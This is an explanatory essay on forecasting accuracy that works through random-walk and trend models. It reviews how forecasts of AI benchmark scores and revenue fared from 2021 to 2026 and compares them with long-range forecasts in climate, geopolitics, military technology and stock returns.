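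The choice of model alone can greatly change a forecast. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the machines that split water to make hydrogen, found that defensible models gave materially different cost projections even with the same assumed learning rate. Models can differ, for example, in whether they assume that manufacturers in China learn from production in Europe.

A random walk with drift also has no upper limit, but many technologies spread along an S-curve, growing fast and then leveling off. A forecaster who sees only the early growth may mistake it for a permanent trend. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis on energy forecasting, Wagenvoort (2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting such curves and develops a method that draws on how earlier technologies spread.

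All of these tests concern costs or production. Farmer and Lafond chose costs because the data were available and comparable across technologies. AI ability has no unit as stable as dollars per watt, and most measures of it are only a few years old. With a seven-year record, uncertainty about the drift adds as much error to a forecast seven years ahead as future shocks do.

### Levels and dates

When a quantity doubles every few months, there is little doubt that it will keep growing, but forecasters disagree about how fast. How large their disagreement looks depends on whether they predict its level on a given date or when it will reach a given level.

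Suppose one forecaster thinks AI's task time horizon doubles every four months and another thinks it doubles every seven, roughly the range METR has measured. Over five years, the first expects 15 doublings, a rise of about 33,000-fold. The second expects 8.6 doublings, or about 380-fold, so their forecasts differ by a factor of 86. But a thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, so the first expects it after 40 months and the second after 70, a difference of two and a half years.

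Forecast error can correctly be described as an error in level or in date, but the two descriptions diverge further as the forecast extends. If one forecast assumes a doubling time of four months and another assumes seven, their predicted levels differ by a factor of about 7,400 after ten years. Their predicted dates for a millionfold rise are 80 and 140 months away, a gap of five years but a ratio of only 1.75. A forecaster with the wrong doubling time will therefore look very inaccurate if judged on the level in a given year, and perhaps quite good if judged on the date. Comparing two forecasters' records requires scoring them on the same kind of question.

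Random shocks also affect dates. Let *a* be the distance to a threshold on the logarithmic scale. If the drift is known and positive, a random walk reaches the threshold after an average of *a* ÷ drift years. The typical spread around that average is √(*a* × volatility² ÷ drift³). With the earlier drift of 0.1 and volatility of 0.3, the results are:

| Threshold | Average wait | Typical spread | Spread as a share of the wait |
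|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 6.9 years | 7.9 years | 114% |
| Tenfold rise | 23 years | 14.4 years | 63% |
| Thousandfold rise | 69 years | 24.9 years | 36% |

The error in years grows with the predicted wait, but more slowly than the wait does, so the relative error shrinks. A forecast of seven years for the doubling could easily be off by more than seven years, while a forecast of 69 years for the thousandfold rise will probably be off by more years but by a smaller share of the wait. The distribution of waits is also lopsided, with a few very long waits pulling the average up, so the threshold is more likely than not to be reached before the average date.

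The relative error stops shrinking if the drift is uncertain. In the example of the two doubling times, the later date is always 1.75 times as far away as the earlier one. The forecaster with only ten years of noisy data sees a 15% chance that the drift is not positive, and if it is negative, the quantity may never reach the threshold. They therefore can't give an average date, but they can still give a median or the chance of reaching the threshold by a certain year.

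Cost milestones for transistors are much easier to date. At the drift and volatility that Farmer and Lafond measured, a thousandfold fall in cost would take about 13.8 years. Random shocks cause a typical error of 1.8 years in that date, and uncertainty about the drift, estimated from 37 yearly changes, causes about 1.1 years. Because the variances add, the combined error is about 2.1 years, though correlated noise would increase it somewhat. The equivalent error in a forecast of the cost 13.8 years ahead is a factor of 2.8 in either direction.

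### Quantities that return to a trend

In a random walk, the effects of a shock last forever, so a bad year lowers every later value. Some other quantities return to a trend after a shock, and their forecast error stops growing.

Suppose half of any gap between the quantity and its trend closes each year. A shock of 0.3 shrinks to 0.15 after one year and 0.075 after two. If the trend is known and a fraction *k* of each gap survives to the following year, the error variance after *T* years is volatility² × (1 − *k*²ᵀ) ÷ (1 − *k*²). With a volatility of 0.3 and *k* = 0.5, the typical error is 0.30 after one year, 0.34 after two, and about 0.35 from five years onward, even a century ahead. If *k* = 0, the whole gap closes within a year and the error is the same at every horizon.

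Temperature tends to return toward its usual level, so a hot week in March does not make July warmer. Fossil fuel prices behave somewhat like this. Way and colleagues treat a random walk as a useful approximation for about a decade, but over longer periods prices tend to return toward their usual level. Adjusted for inflation, they are now close to what they were 140 years ago.

The trend usually has to be estimated here too, and Sampson found that this uncertainty again makes the error variance grow with the square of the horizon. It starts from a much smaller base, though. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, derived an approximate formula for a quantity that returns to its trend within a year:

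error variance = volatility² × (1 + 4/*m* + 12*T*/*m*² + 12*T*²/*m*³).

With ten years of data and a volatility of 0.3, the typical error 25 years ahead is about 1.0 if yearly values always return to a trend line, compared with 2.8 for the random walk. The slope can be estimated much more precisely from such values than from values that wander.

Choosing the wrong model can therefore create false confidence. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks with a drift of 2.5% per period and fitted a straight line to 100 observations of each. The usual formula gave a typical error of 0.04 percentage points for the slope, but the estimated slopes varied by 0.51 points, about twelve times as much. The opposite mistake, fitting a random walk to data that return to a trend, made the slope look about ten times less certain than it was.

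Short records make it hard to tell which model is right. Most of Farmer and Lafond's series were too short for the standard tests, but the random walk forecast better on average than a fixed trend, especially over short periods. The teaching note *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals* says most economists find the fixed-trend intervals too optimistic, because real outcomes fall outside them too often.

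A forecaster who relies on a fixed trend for AI should be able to explain what brings progress back to that trend after a shock. Competition might do so if a delay at one company leaves an opening for others. But if a discovery comes three years early and everyone builds on it, there is no clear reason for later progress to slow until it is back on the old trend. A smooth graph of past progress is not enough to show that progress returns to a fixed trend, since a random walk with a strong drift can look smooth too.

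### Chains of steps and alternative routes

Many forecasts about AI concern events with no measured quantity to extrapolate. A forecaster may then break the event into parts, and the resulting forecast depends heavily on whether the event requires all of them or only one.

Suppose an outcome requires ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Now suppose an outcome can happen by any of five independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the chance that at least one works is 83%. A constant hazard rate works like the routes, because each year is another chance for the event to happen.

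The two structures can also be combined. If each of five independent routes requires ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, then each route has a 35% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. A forecaster who believed this could correctly say that any particular route will probably fail and that the outcome will probably happen, but would have no good way to say which route will work.

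These results assume that steps and routes succeed or fail independently, which is rarely realistic. Steps and routes in AI research share chips, money, people and ideas, so success in one place often makes success elsewhere more likely. This positive correlation raises the chance of completing a chain of steps. Suppose a field's basic approach is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and each of ten steps has a 99% chance of success if the approach is sound and an 81% chance if it is flawed. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of completing all ten rises from 35% to 51%. If the steps all succeeded or failed together, the chance of completing all ten would be 90%.

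Correlation has the opposite effect on alternative routes, lowering the chance that at least one works. Suppose all five routes depend on a supply of chips that has a 50% chance of materializing. If it does, each route has a 60% chance of working, and otherwise none of them can work. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 49.5%, down from 83% if the routes were independent. Adding more routes could never raise it above 50%, because they would all need the chips. If the five routes always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 30%, the same as for a single route.

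Negative correlation reverses both effects. If money spent on one step comes out of the budget for another, the steps in a chain are less likely to all succeed. If people move to other routes when one fails, at least one route is more likely to succeed.

Multiplying the probabilities in a ten-step chain correctly gives 35% if each 90% is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones have. This holds whether or not the steps are correlated. The product is too low only when the forecaster has judged each step separately and ignored that success in the earlier steps is evidence that the later ones will succeed too. Someone estimating the tenth step should first imagine that the other nine have already succeeded.

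Correlation between delays also affects forecast dates. If ten steps must happen in sequence and each takes two years, give or take one, the whole chain takes 20 years on average. If the delays are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error for the total is √10, or about 3.2 years. The date of the last step is more predictable in relative terms (16%) than the length of any single step (50%). But if one cause, such as a shortage of chips, slows every step, the delays don't cancel and the typical error can be as large as ten years.

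## Checking how well near-term AI forecasts have done

Anyone can check a forecast about a benchmark or milestone once its date has passed, and since 2021 several groups have collected and scored such forecasts. The errors in predicted benchmark scores range from less than one percentage point to more than sixty.

### From Steinhardt's contests to the 2022 tournament

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started one of the first AI forecasting contests. He offered prizes through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, for predicting the best score on four benchmarks each June until 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, reported that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, but the best score was 50.3%. They had predicted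 only a little over 50% for 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly high. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. They were somewhat too optimistic about a benchmark that tests whether image classifiers can correctly classify deliberately altered pictures.

Some forecasts were more accurate in the second year. Steinhardt had registered his own, and in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) he reported that the new MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

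A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, which the institute analyzed in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results AI later achieved. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts, and the Olympiad gold medal is the milestone Yudkowsky and Christiano had bet on.

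| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four outcomes depended on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The participants did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tons in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed much more expensive than they had predicted.

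Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: trend extrapolation and the no-change forecast, which assumes that a quantity stays at its latest value. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On MATH, a no-change forecast would have done badly, since the best score rose from 50% to almost 70% within a year. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

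### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters predicted benchmark scores much better in a survey about 2025. Around the start of that year, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected forecasts from 421 people. It reached most of them through social media and its newsletter, and they were mostly early in their careers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. Two of the starting scores rose sharply while the survey was open because OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

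| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%; 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%; 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
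| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and within 13 points on every other benchmark except Cybench. It also beat a no-change forecast on all six questions. Near-term AI forecasting is therefore not always hard, although these respondents were forecasting only one year ahead and already knew about the surprises of 2022 and 2023.

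The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. About a third of respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3 passed their median forecast for the end of 2025 before that year began. The median forecast of those who answered later was somewhat too high. Combining the two groups partly offset these errors and gave a figure of 40%.

More than a third of respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The true value fell inside 87% of these ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. This is a weak test of calibration because each question has a single outcome, so everyone who expected slow revenue growth was wrong at the same time.

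Part of the error on revenue came from the starting figure, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the real total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure explains roughly half of the miss (a factor of 1.36), and faster-than-expected growth explains the rest (a factor of 1.4).

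Cotra, who placed third in the survey, made the same mistake. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had predicted revenue of about $17 billion and had been too high on most of the benchmarks. She noted that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but the result was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4%. A forecast of no change would have been much closer.

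### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's next survey closed on January 25, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, which helped create it. It covers progress in 2026, so nobody can score it in full until the year ends. Several other forecasts for 2026 are already out of date.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in late 2025 about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

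That October, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too low. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

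Todd said he had been too cautious as well. After joining the institute's panel in August 2025, he forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd's figures, they had $100 billion by July.

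The largest errors were in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, and their median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like these in about 2054. Todd reports that AI appeared to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

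Todd's ranking of the groups might look different in a slower period, because people who always predict rapid progress do best when progress is rapid. Some forecasts, such as the *AI 2027* scenario, were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%. Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

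Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show a smaller gap. In January she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. That implies around five successes out of ten. She reviewed the list on August 13 in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a simple visual novel. It had arguably also produced publishable mathematics, which was on the harder list, but it was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests. With more than four months left, that made three or four of the expected five, and she estimated that AI was reaching the tasks 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She cautioned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them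 easier for AI too.

### Why a single score is hard to predict

The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day Steinhardt's question closed. If it had come out a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and Hypermind's forecast would have been slightly too high instead of far too low. The best score on a benchmark stays flat until someone publishes a better one, and then it jumps. A small error in predicting the date of one release can therefore cause a large error in the predicted score for a given day.

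New training methods can change the size of the jumps. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Steinhardt tried to anticipate such changes for his 2023 forecasts by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how much each would add. Most of them came about, but he forgot that developers would train larger models on more data, and that a new record-holder might be worse than the previous one in some respects. For example, the model that set the 2023 record on MATH had much less specialized mathematical training than the previous record-holder.

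A model's score can also depend on how people test it. OpenAI reported about 24% for o3 on FrontierMath, while the highest score Epoch AI measured was 18.7%. GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH soon after Steinhardt's 2023 question closed, but it used a tool that runs code, and the forecast rules did not allow calculators. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live web pages. Epoch AI first recorded the year-end OSWorld score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%.

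Scores on small tests have more random error. A reader of the LiveCodeBench Pro results pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant five correct answers, and the median expert's forecast of 14% meant about two. Todd gives a higher best score for the end of 2025, 53%, perhaps because the benchmark's problems change over time. The median forecast was 19 percentage points too low by the first score and 39 by the second.

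Researchers also replace benchmarks with new versions, which may not be on the same scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared METR's results for seven systems on the old and new versions of its task time horizon. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A trend that doubled every six months on the old version would therefore double about every five months on the new one. The 2.3-fold estimate is rough because it is based on only seven systems, and its 95% range is 2.03 to 2.62.

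A model's score can drift even when neither the model nor the type of question changes. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 fixed models on 12 sets of dated material, including patents, court cases and medical papers. A model's latest yearly score predicted its score on the following year's material with about a third less error than its average over all previous years did. On monthly data, methods that took account of the pattern over time did better still. These results support simple forecasting rules, but for an easier problem than the one in the surveys, because nobody had to predict how good a new model would be.

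Laboratories decide which benchmarks to work on and which results to publish. Some AI Digest respondents expected companies to concentrate on SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic often puts first in its announcements. Many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because evidence of strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny, and this seems to be one reason their Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. A question about the risk of AI persuading people became impossible to score when OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework.

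Companies also disclose little about what goes into their models. In Costa's sample, 19 of the 27 systems with unpublished weights had no public estimate of the computing power used in training, including all of those from 2026. Forecasters who want to predict scores from computing power must therefore rely mostly on older or openly released models.

Progress also tends to slow as scores approach a benchmark's ceiling. To get from 71.7% to the predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified, AI systems needed to eliminate 58% of their remaining failures, and they eliminated about a third. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the questions are faulty, so 88% was close to the highest score possible. When scores are very low, people underestimate progress instead. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

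Some of these errors matter much less for long-term forecasts. The day a laboratory published a result in 2022, or a rule about calculators, has almost no bearing on what AI will be able to do in 2040. Errors about the rate of progress matter more because, unlike these, they build up over time, as with the uncertain drift in a random walk. A forecaster who misses because a new training method has permanently sped up progress therefore has more reason to revise their long-term view than one who misses because of a release date.

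### Whether near-term accuracy identifies better long-term forecasters

If skill at near-term questions carried over to long-term ones, people with the best recent records would deserve more trust about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

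In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well. Their average scores on the benchmark questions were −0.014 and 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2.

Neither result favors one side of the dispute about AI's future. The AI Futures Project observed that respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right, which would "naively" suggest that AI was on track for HLMI in 2030, the respondents' median date. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were just as accurate, so the same reasoning would also support their later dates.

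Forecasters with equal scores can make different mistakes. Kokotajlo, who expected AGI early, came 41st out of 413. He did well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected, and worst on RE-Bench, where he overestimated progress. The survey also offers little information about people who expect HLMI in 2080 or never, since 90% of respondents expected it by 2040.

Near-term and long-term skill may still be related. The tournament compared forecasters' near-term accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, and nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are accurate. Suppose the right estimate for some risk is 5%. Good forecasters might all say between 4% and 6%, while half of the poor ones say 1% and half say 9%. Both groups average 5%, so accuracy would have no correlation with the size of the estimate, even though the good forecasters were much closer to the truth.

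Luck also makes a real connection harder to detect. If only a quarter of the variation in people's accuracy scores came from lasting skill, any correlation between skill and risk estimates would appear half as large (the square root of one quarter), so a true correlation of 0.2 would look like 0.1. With 169 people, the typical random error in a correlation is about 0.08, so a result of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from zero. There was also little difference in skill to compare, since the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

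The accuracy scores combined AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and skill at forecasting those may not help much with AI. On the four AI outcomes alone, domain experts were more accurate than superforecasters. The experts also gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. The experts' better accuracy on AI gives little reason to prefer their longer-range views, because it comes largely from one surprise about language models, and a group that simply expected more progress of every kind would have done just as well.

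The same uncertainty now applies to AI systems that make forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of question. More evidence about the human forecasters will come in 2030, when the next group of tournament questions resolves. The institute can then compare the same people's accuracy over two or three years with their accuracy over about eight.

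## Checking how well long-range forecasts have done

Most long-range AI forecasts can't be checked for decades, so the best evidence about how well such forecasts do comes from other fields. Researchers have compared old forecasts of the climate, world politics and technology with what happened decades later. Some of those forecasts did well, but for reasons that may not apply to AI.

### Weather and climate

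Weather forecasts lose most of their value within about two weeks, yet climate scientists in the 1970s predicted the warming of the following decades fairly well. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained in 1975 how both are possible. Forecasters can predict from starting conditions, by measuring today's atmosphere and calculating what it will do next, but small measurement errors grow until the forecast is no better than the average for the season. They can also predict from outside conditions, by calculating how average weather will respond to a change in something like sunlight or carbon dioxide. Errors in measuring today's weather have little effect on that calculation.

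Suppose the world warms by 0.02°C a year, and a typical year is 0.1°C above or below the trend. Next year has only a 56% chance of being warmer than this year, but the year 25 years from now has a chance of over 99.9%. The typical forecast error is the same in both cases, as it is for any quantity that returns at once to a known trend.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each one with observed temperatures up to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came earlier. Ten matched the observed warming, meaning that the 95% range for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

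Some of these errors came from wrong predictions of emissions, which depend on economic growth, technology and policy. So the team also compared how much warming each model produced for a given change in the Earth's energy balance. By that measure, 14 of the 17 matched observations. A 1988 projection by James Hansen's group at NASA, for example, overestimated later warming by about 54%, but it also assumed that greenhouse gases and other human influences would grow 27% faster than they did. Correcting for that reduces the overestimate to about 21%, which is within the uncertainty.

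The corrected test shows that most models were right about what would happen if emissions followed a certain path. But someone in 1988 who wanted to know the temperature in 2017 also had to predict emissions. An AI forecast that depends on how much companies will spend on chips has the same weakness.

Some projections were also accurate partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s exaggerated the warming by treating the atmosphere as if it adjusted to extra carbon dioxide at once, but underestimated it by leaving out all other influences. One 1970 projection scored 0.91 for its temperatures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a no-change forecast, but 0.41 after the correction. The average score for all the projections was 0.69 with or without the correction.

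Even so, the early projections correctly predicted warming in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for a few decades. Extending that trend would have given the wrong direction. The modelers got it right because they had a physical theory of what carbon dioxide does. A short test would have shown little about their accuracy. Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of temperatures were too few to judge it.

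### World politics

Political forecasters have no theory as reliable as the physics of carbon dioxide. In 2015 Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified superforecasters, saw no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Sempere quotes this remark in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* and points out that Tetlock later found some evidence in his own old data.

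*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists and well-educated generalists estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that various borders would change. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

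| Subject | Years ahead | No-change forecast | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with the forecast horizon for both nuclear status and borders, about 2.5 times as fast for borders. The nuclear specialists only tied with a no-change forecast at five years, but easily beat it at 10 and 25. Hardly any country changed its nuclear status within five years, so a no-change forecast was nearly unbeatable. Over 25 years there was more change to predict. A long-range forecast can therefore be less accurate than a short-range one and still improve more on the assumption that nothing will change.

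On average, the specialists gave a 72% chance to countries that did become declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to countries that did not. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists had no significant advantage in forecasting border changes at any horizon. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the politics behind border changes. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

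This evidence is thin, partly because only those three countries changed status. The 1988 group had only four nuclear specialists and the 1997 group had eleven, and they spent about a minute on each country. The main significance test used 126 combinations of country, survey year and horizon, but Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests alone determined the outcome of several. Tetlock's team also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, so the results provide little evidence about subjects that change quickly.

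Forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period got longer. Someone who gives a 10% chance over five years and expects the risk to stay steady should give 41% over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave less than this calculation implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to it.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave 11% for the next 25 years and generalists gave 18%, so the specialists scored better when it didn't happen. A single use would have reversed the ranking. For the period to 2097, specialists gave 40% and generalists gave 42%, so knowing which of them had the better record makes almost no difference to the longer forecast.

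Sempere describes the general problem with scoring forecasts of rare events. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is a 60% chance that it won't happen in 25 years. If it doesn't, someone who always said 0% will have a better record than someone who always gave the correct 2%. People who foresee a catastrophe may look like worse forecasters until it happens.

### Technology forecasts

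For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Their sources included research reports, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average rating was 0.76. But Fye and colleagues, in an earlier study that Kott and Perconti cite, found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking at least 11 years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 to 39% of shorter-range ones.

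Different scoring rules probably explain much of the gap, because it is easier to predict that something will happen by a deadline than to predict when it will happen. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast 25 years ahead could be off by up to 7.5 years. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if the technology had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered experimental use in any developed country by 2020, even if it had arrived 15 years early.

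The success rate for the same 81 forecasts also depends on how generous the scoring is. It rises to 81% if half-true forecasts count as successes, and to 89% if a forecast only has to point toward a promising area of current research. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) summarizes the accuracy as "76% or better".

Nobody knows how hard these forecasts were, because there was no simple rule or group of non-experts to compare them with. Major weapons programs often take two decades, so some of the technologies may already have been in development when the forecasts were made. Kott and Perconti also left out vague forecasts and removed qualifications such as "if research goes well". Most importantly, they didn't count new technologies that nobody had predicted, so a set of forecasts could get a perfect score and still miss the most important invention.

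Forecasts about information technology did better than forecasts about physical technology. The average was 0.87 for sensors, communications, command systems and electronic warfare, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. In a 2002 study, Richard Albright found a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of the others. Albright attributed this to computing's rising ability and falling cost, which was already a sustained trend by 1967, much like the cost trends that Farmer and Lafond tested. This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasts that rely on the price of computing, but less so for forecasts of what people will do with it.

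Luke Muehlhauser looked for better records of long-range forecasts while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and found few he could learn from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he complains that most arguments on the subject rely on anecdotes, with supporters of long-range forecasting listing old forecasts that look prescient and skeptics listing famous failures.

Many old forecasts are also too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 could be right or wrong depending on what "reliable" means. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 against the actual figure, which was about 370. Few old forecasts include probabilities, and without them nobody can check calibration.

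Muehlhauser tried to improve the evidence by commissioning Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), a study of at least 400 old forecasts. Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of the year something would first happen, which led to many odd verdicts. In a footnote to his post, Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

### Why long-run stock returns looked predictable

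Stock returns once seemed to be a clear case of the distant future being easier to predict than the near future. Economists tried to predict returns from the dividend yield (dividends divided by price). The yield explained only a small part of the variation in returns over the next year, but a much larger part over the next several years.

Jacob Boudoukh, Matthew Richardson and Robert Whitelaw showed in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* (2008) that this pattern would appear even if yields predicted nothing. A five-year return is roughly the sum of five one-year returns, and the dividend yield changes slowly. If high yields happen to come before good years in a particular sample, they will also seem to come before good returns in each of the next four years, so the five-year return counts the same coincidence five times.

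If the yield barely changed over five years, its apparent effect on five-year returns would be about five times its effect on one-year returns, so it would explain about 25 (5²) times as much variation. The total variation in returns would be only five times as large, because the variances of independent yearly returns add. The share explained would therefore be about five times as large. A chance correlation that explained 4% of the variation in one-year returns would explain about 20% at five years, or about 16% if 95% of any gap between the yield and its average survived from each year to the next.

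Researchers also often used overlapping periods, which made it look as if they had more evidence than they did. The return for 1990–94 shares four of its five years with the return for 1991–95, and 75 years of data contain only 15 separate five-year periods. Boudoukh and colleagues calculated that even if yields had no predictive power, the one-year and five-year estimates would have a correlation of 94%, so the five-year result added little evidence to the one-year result.

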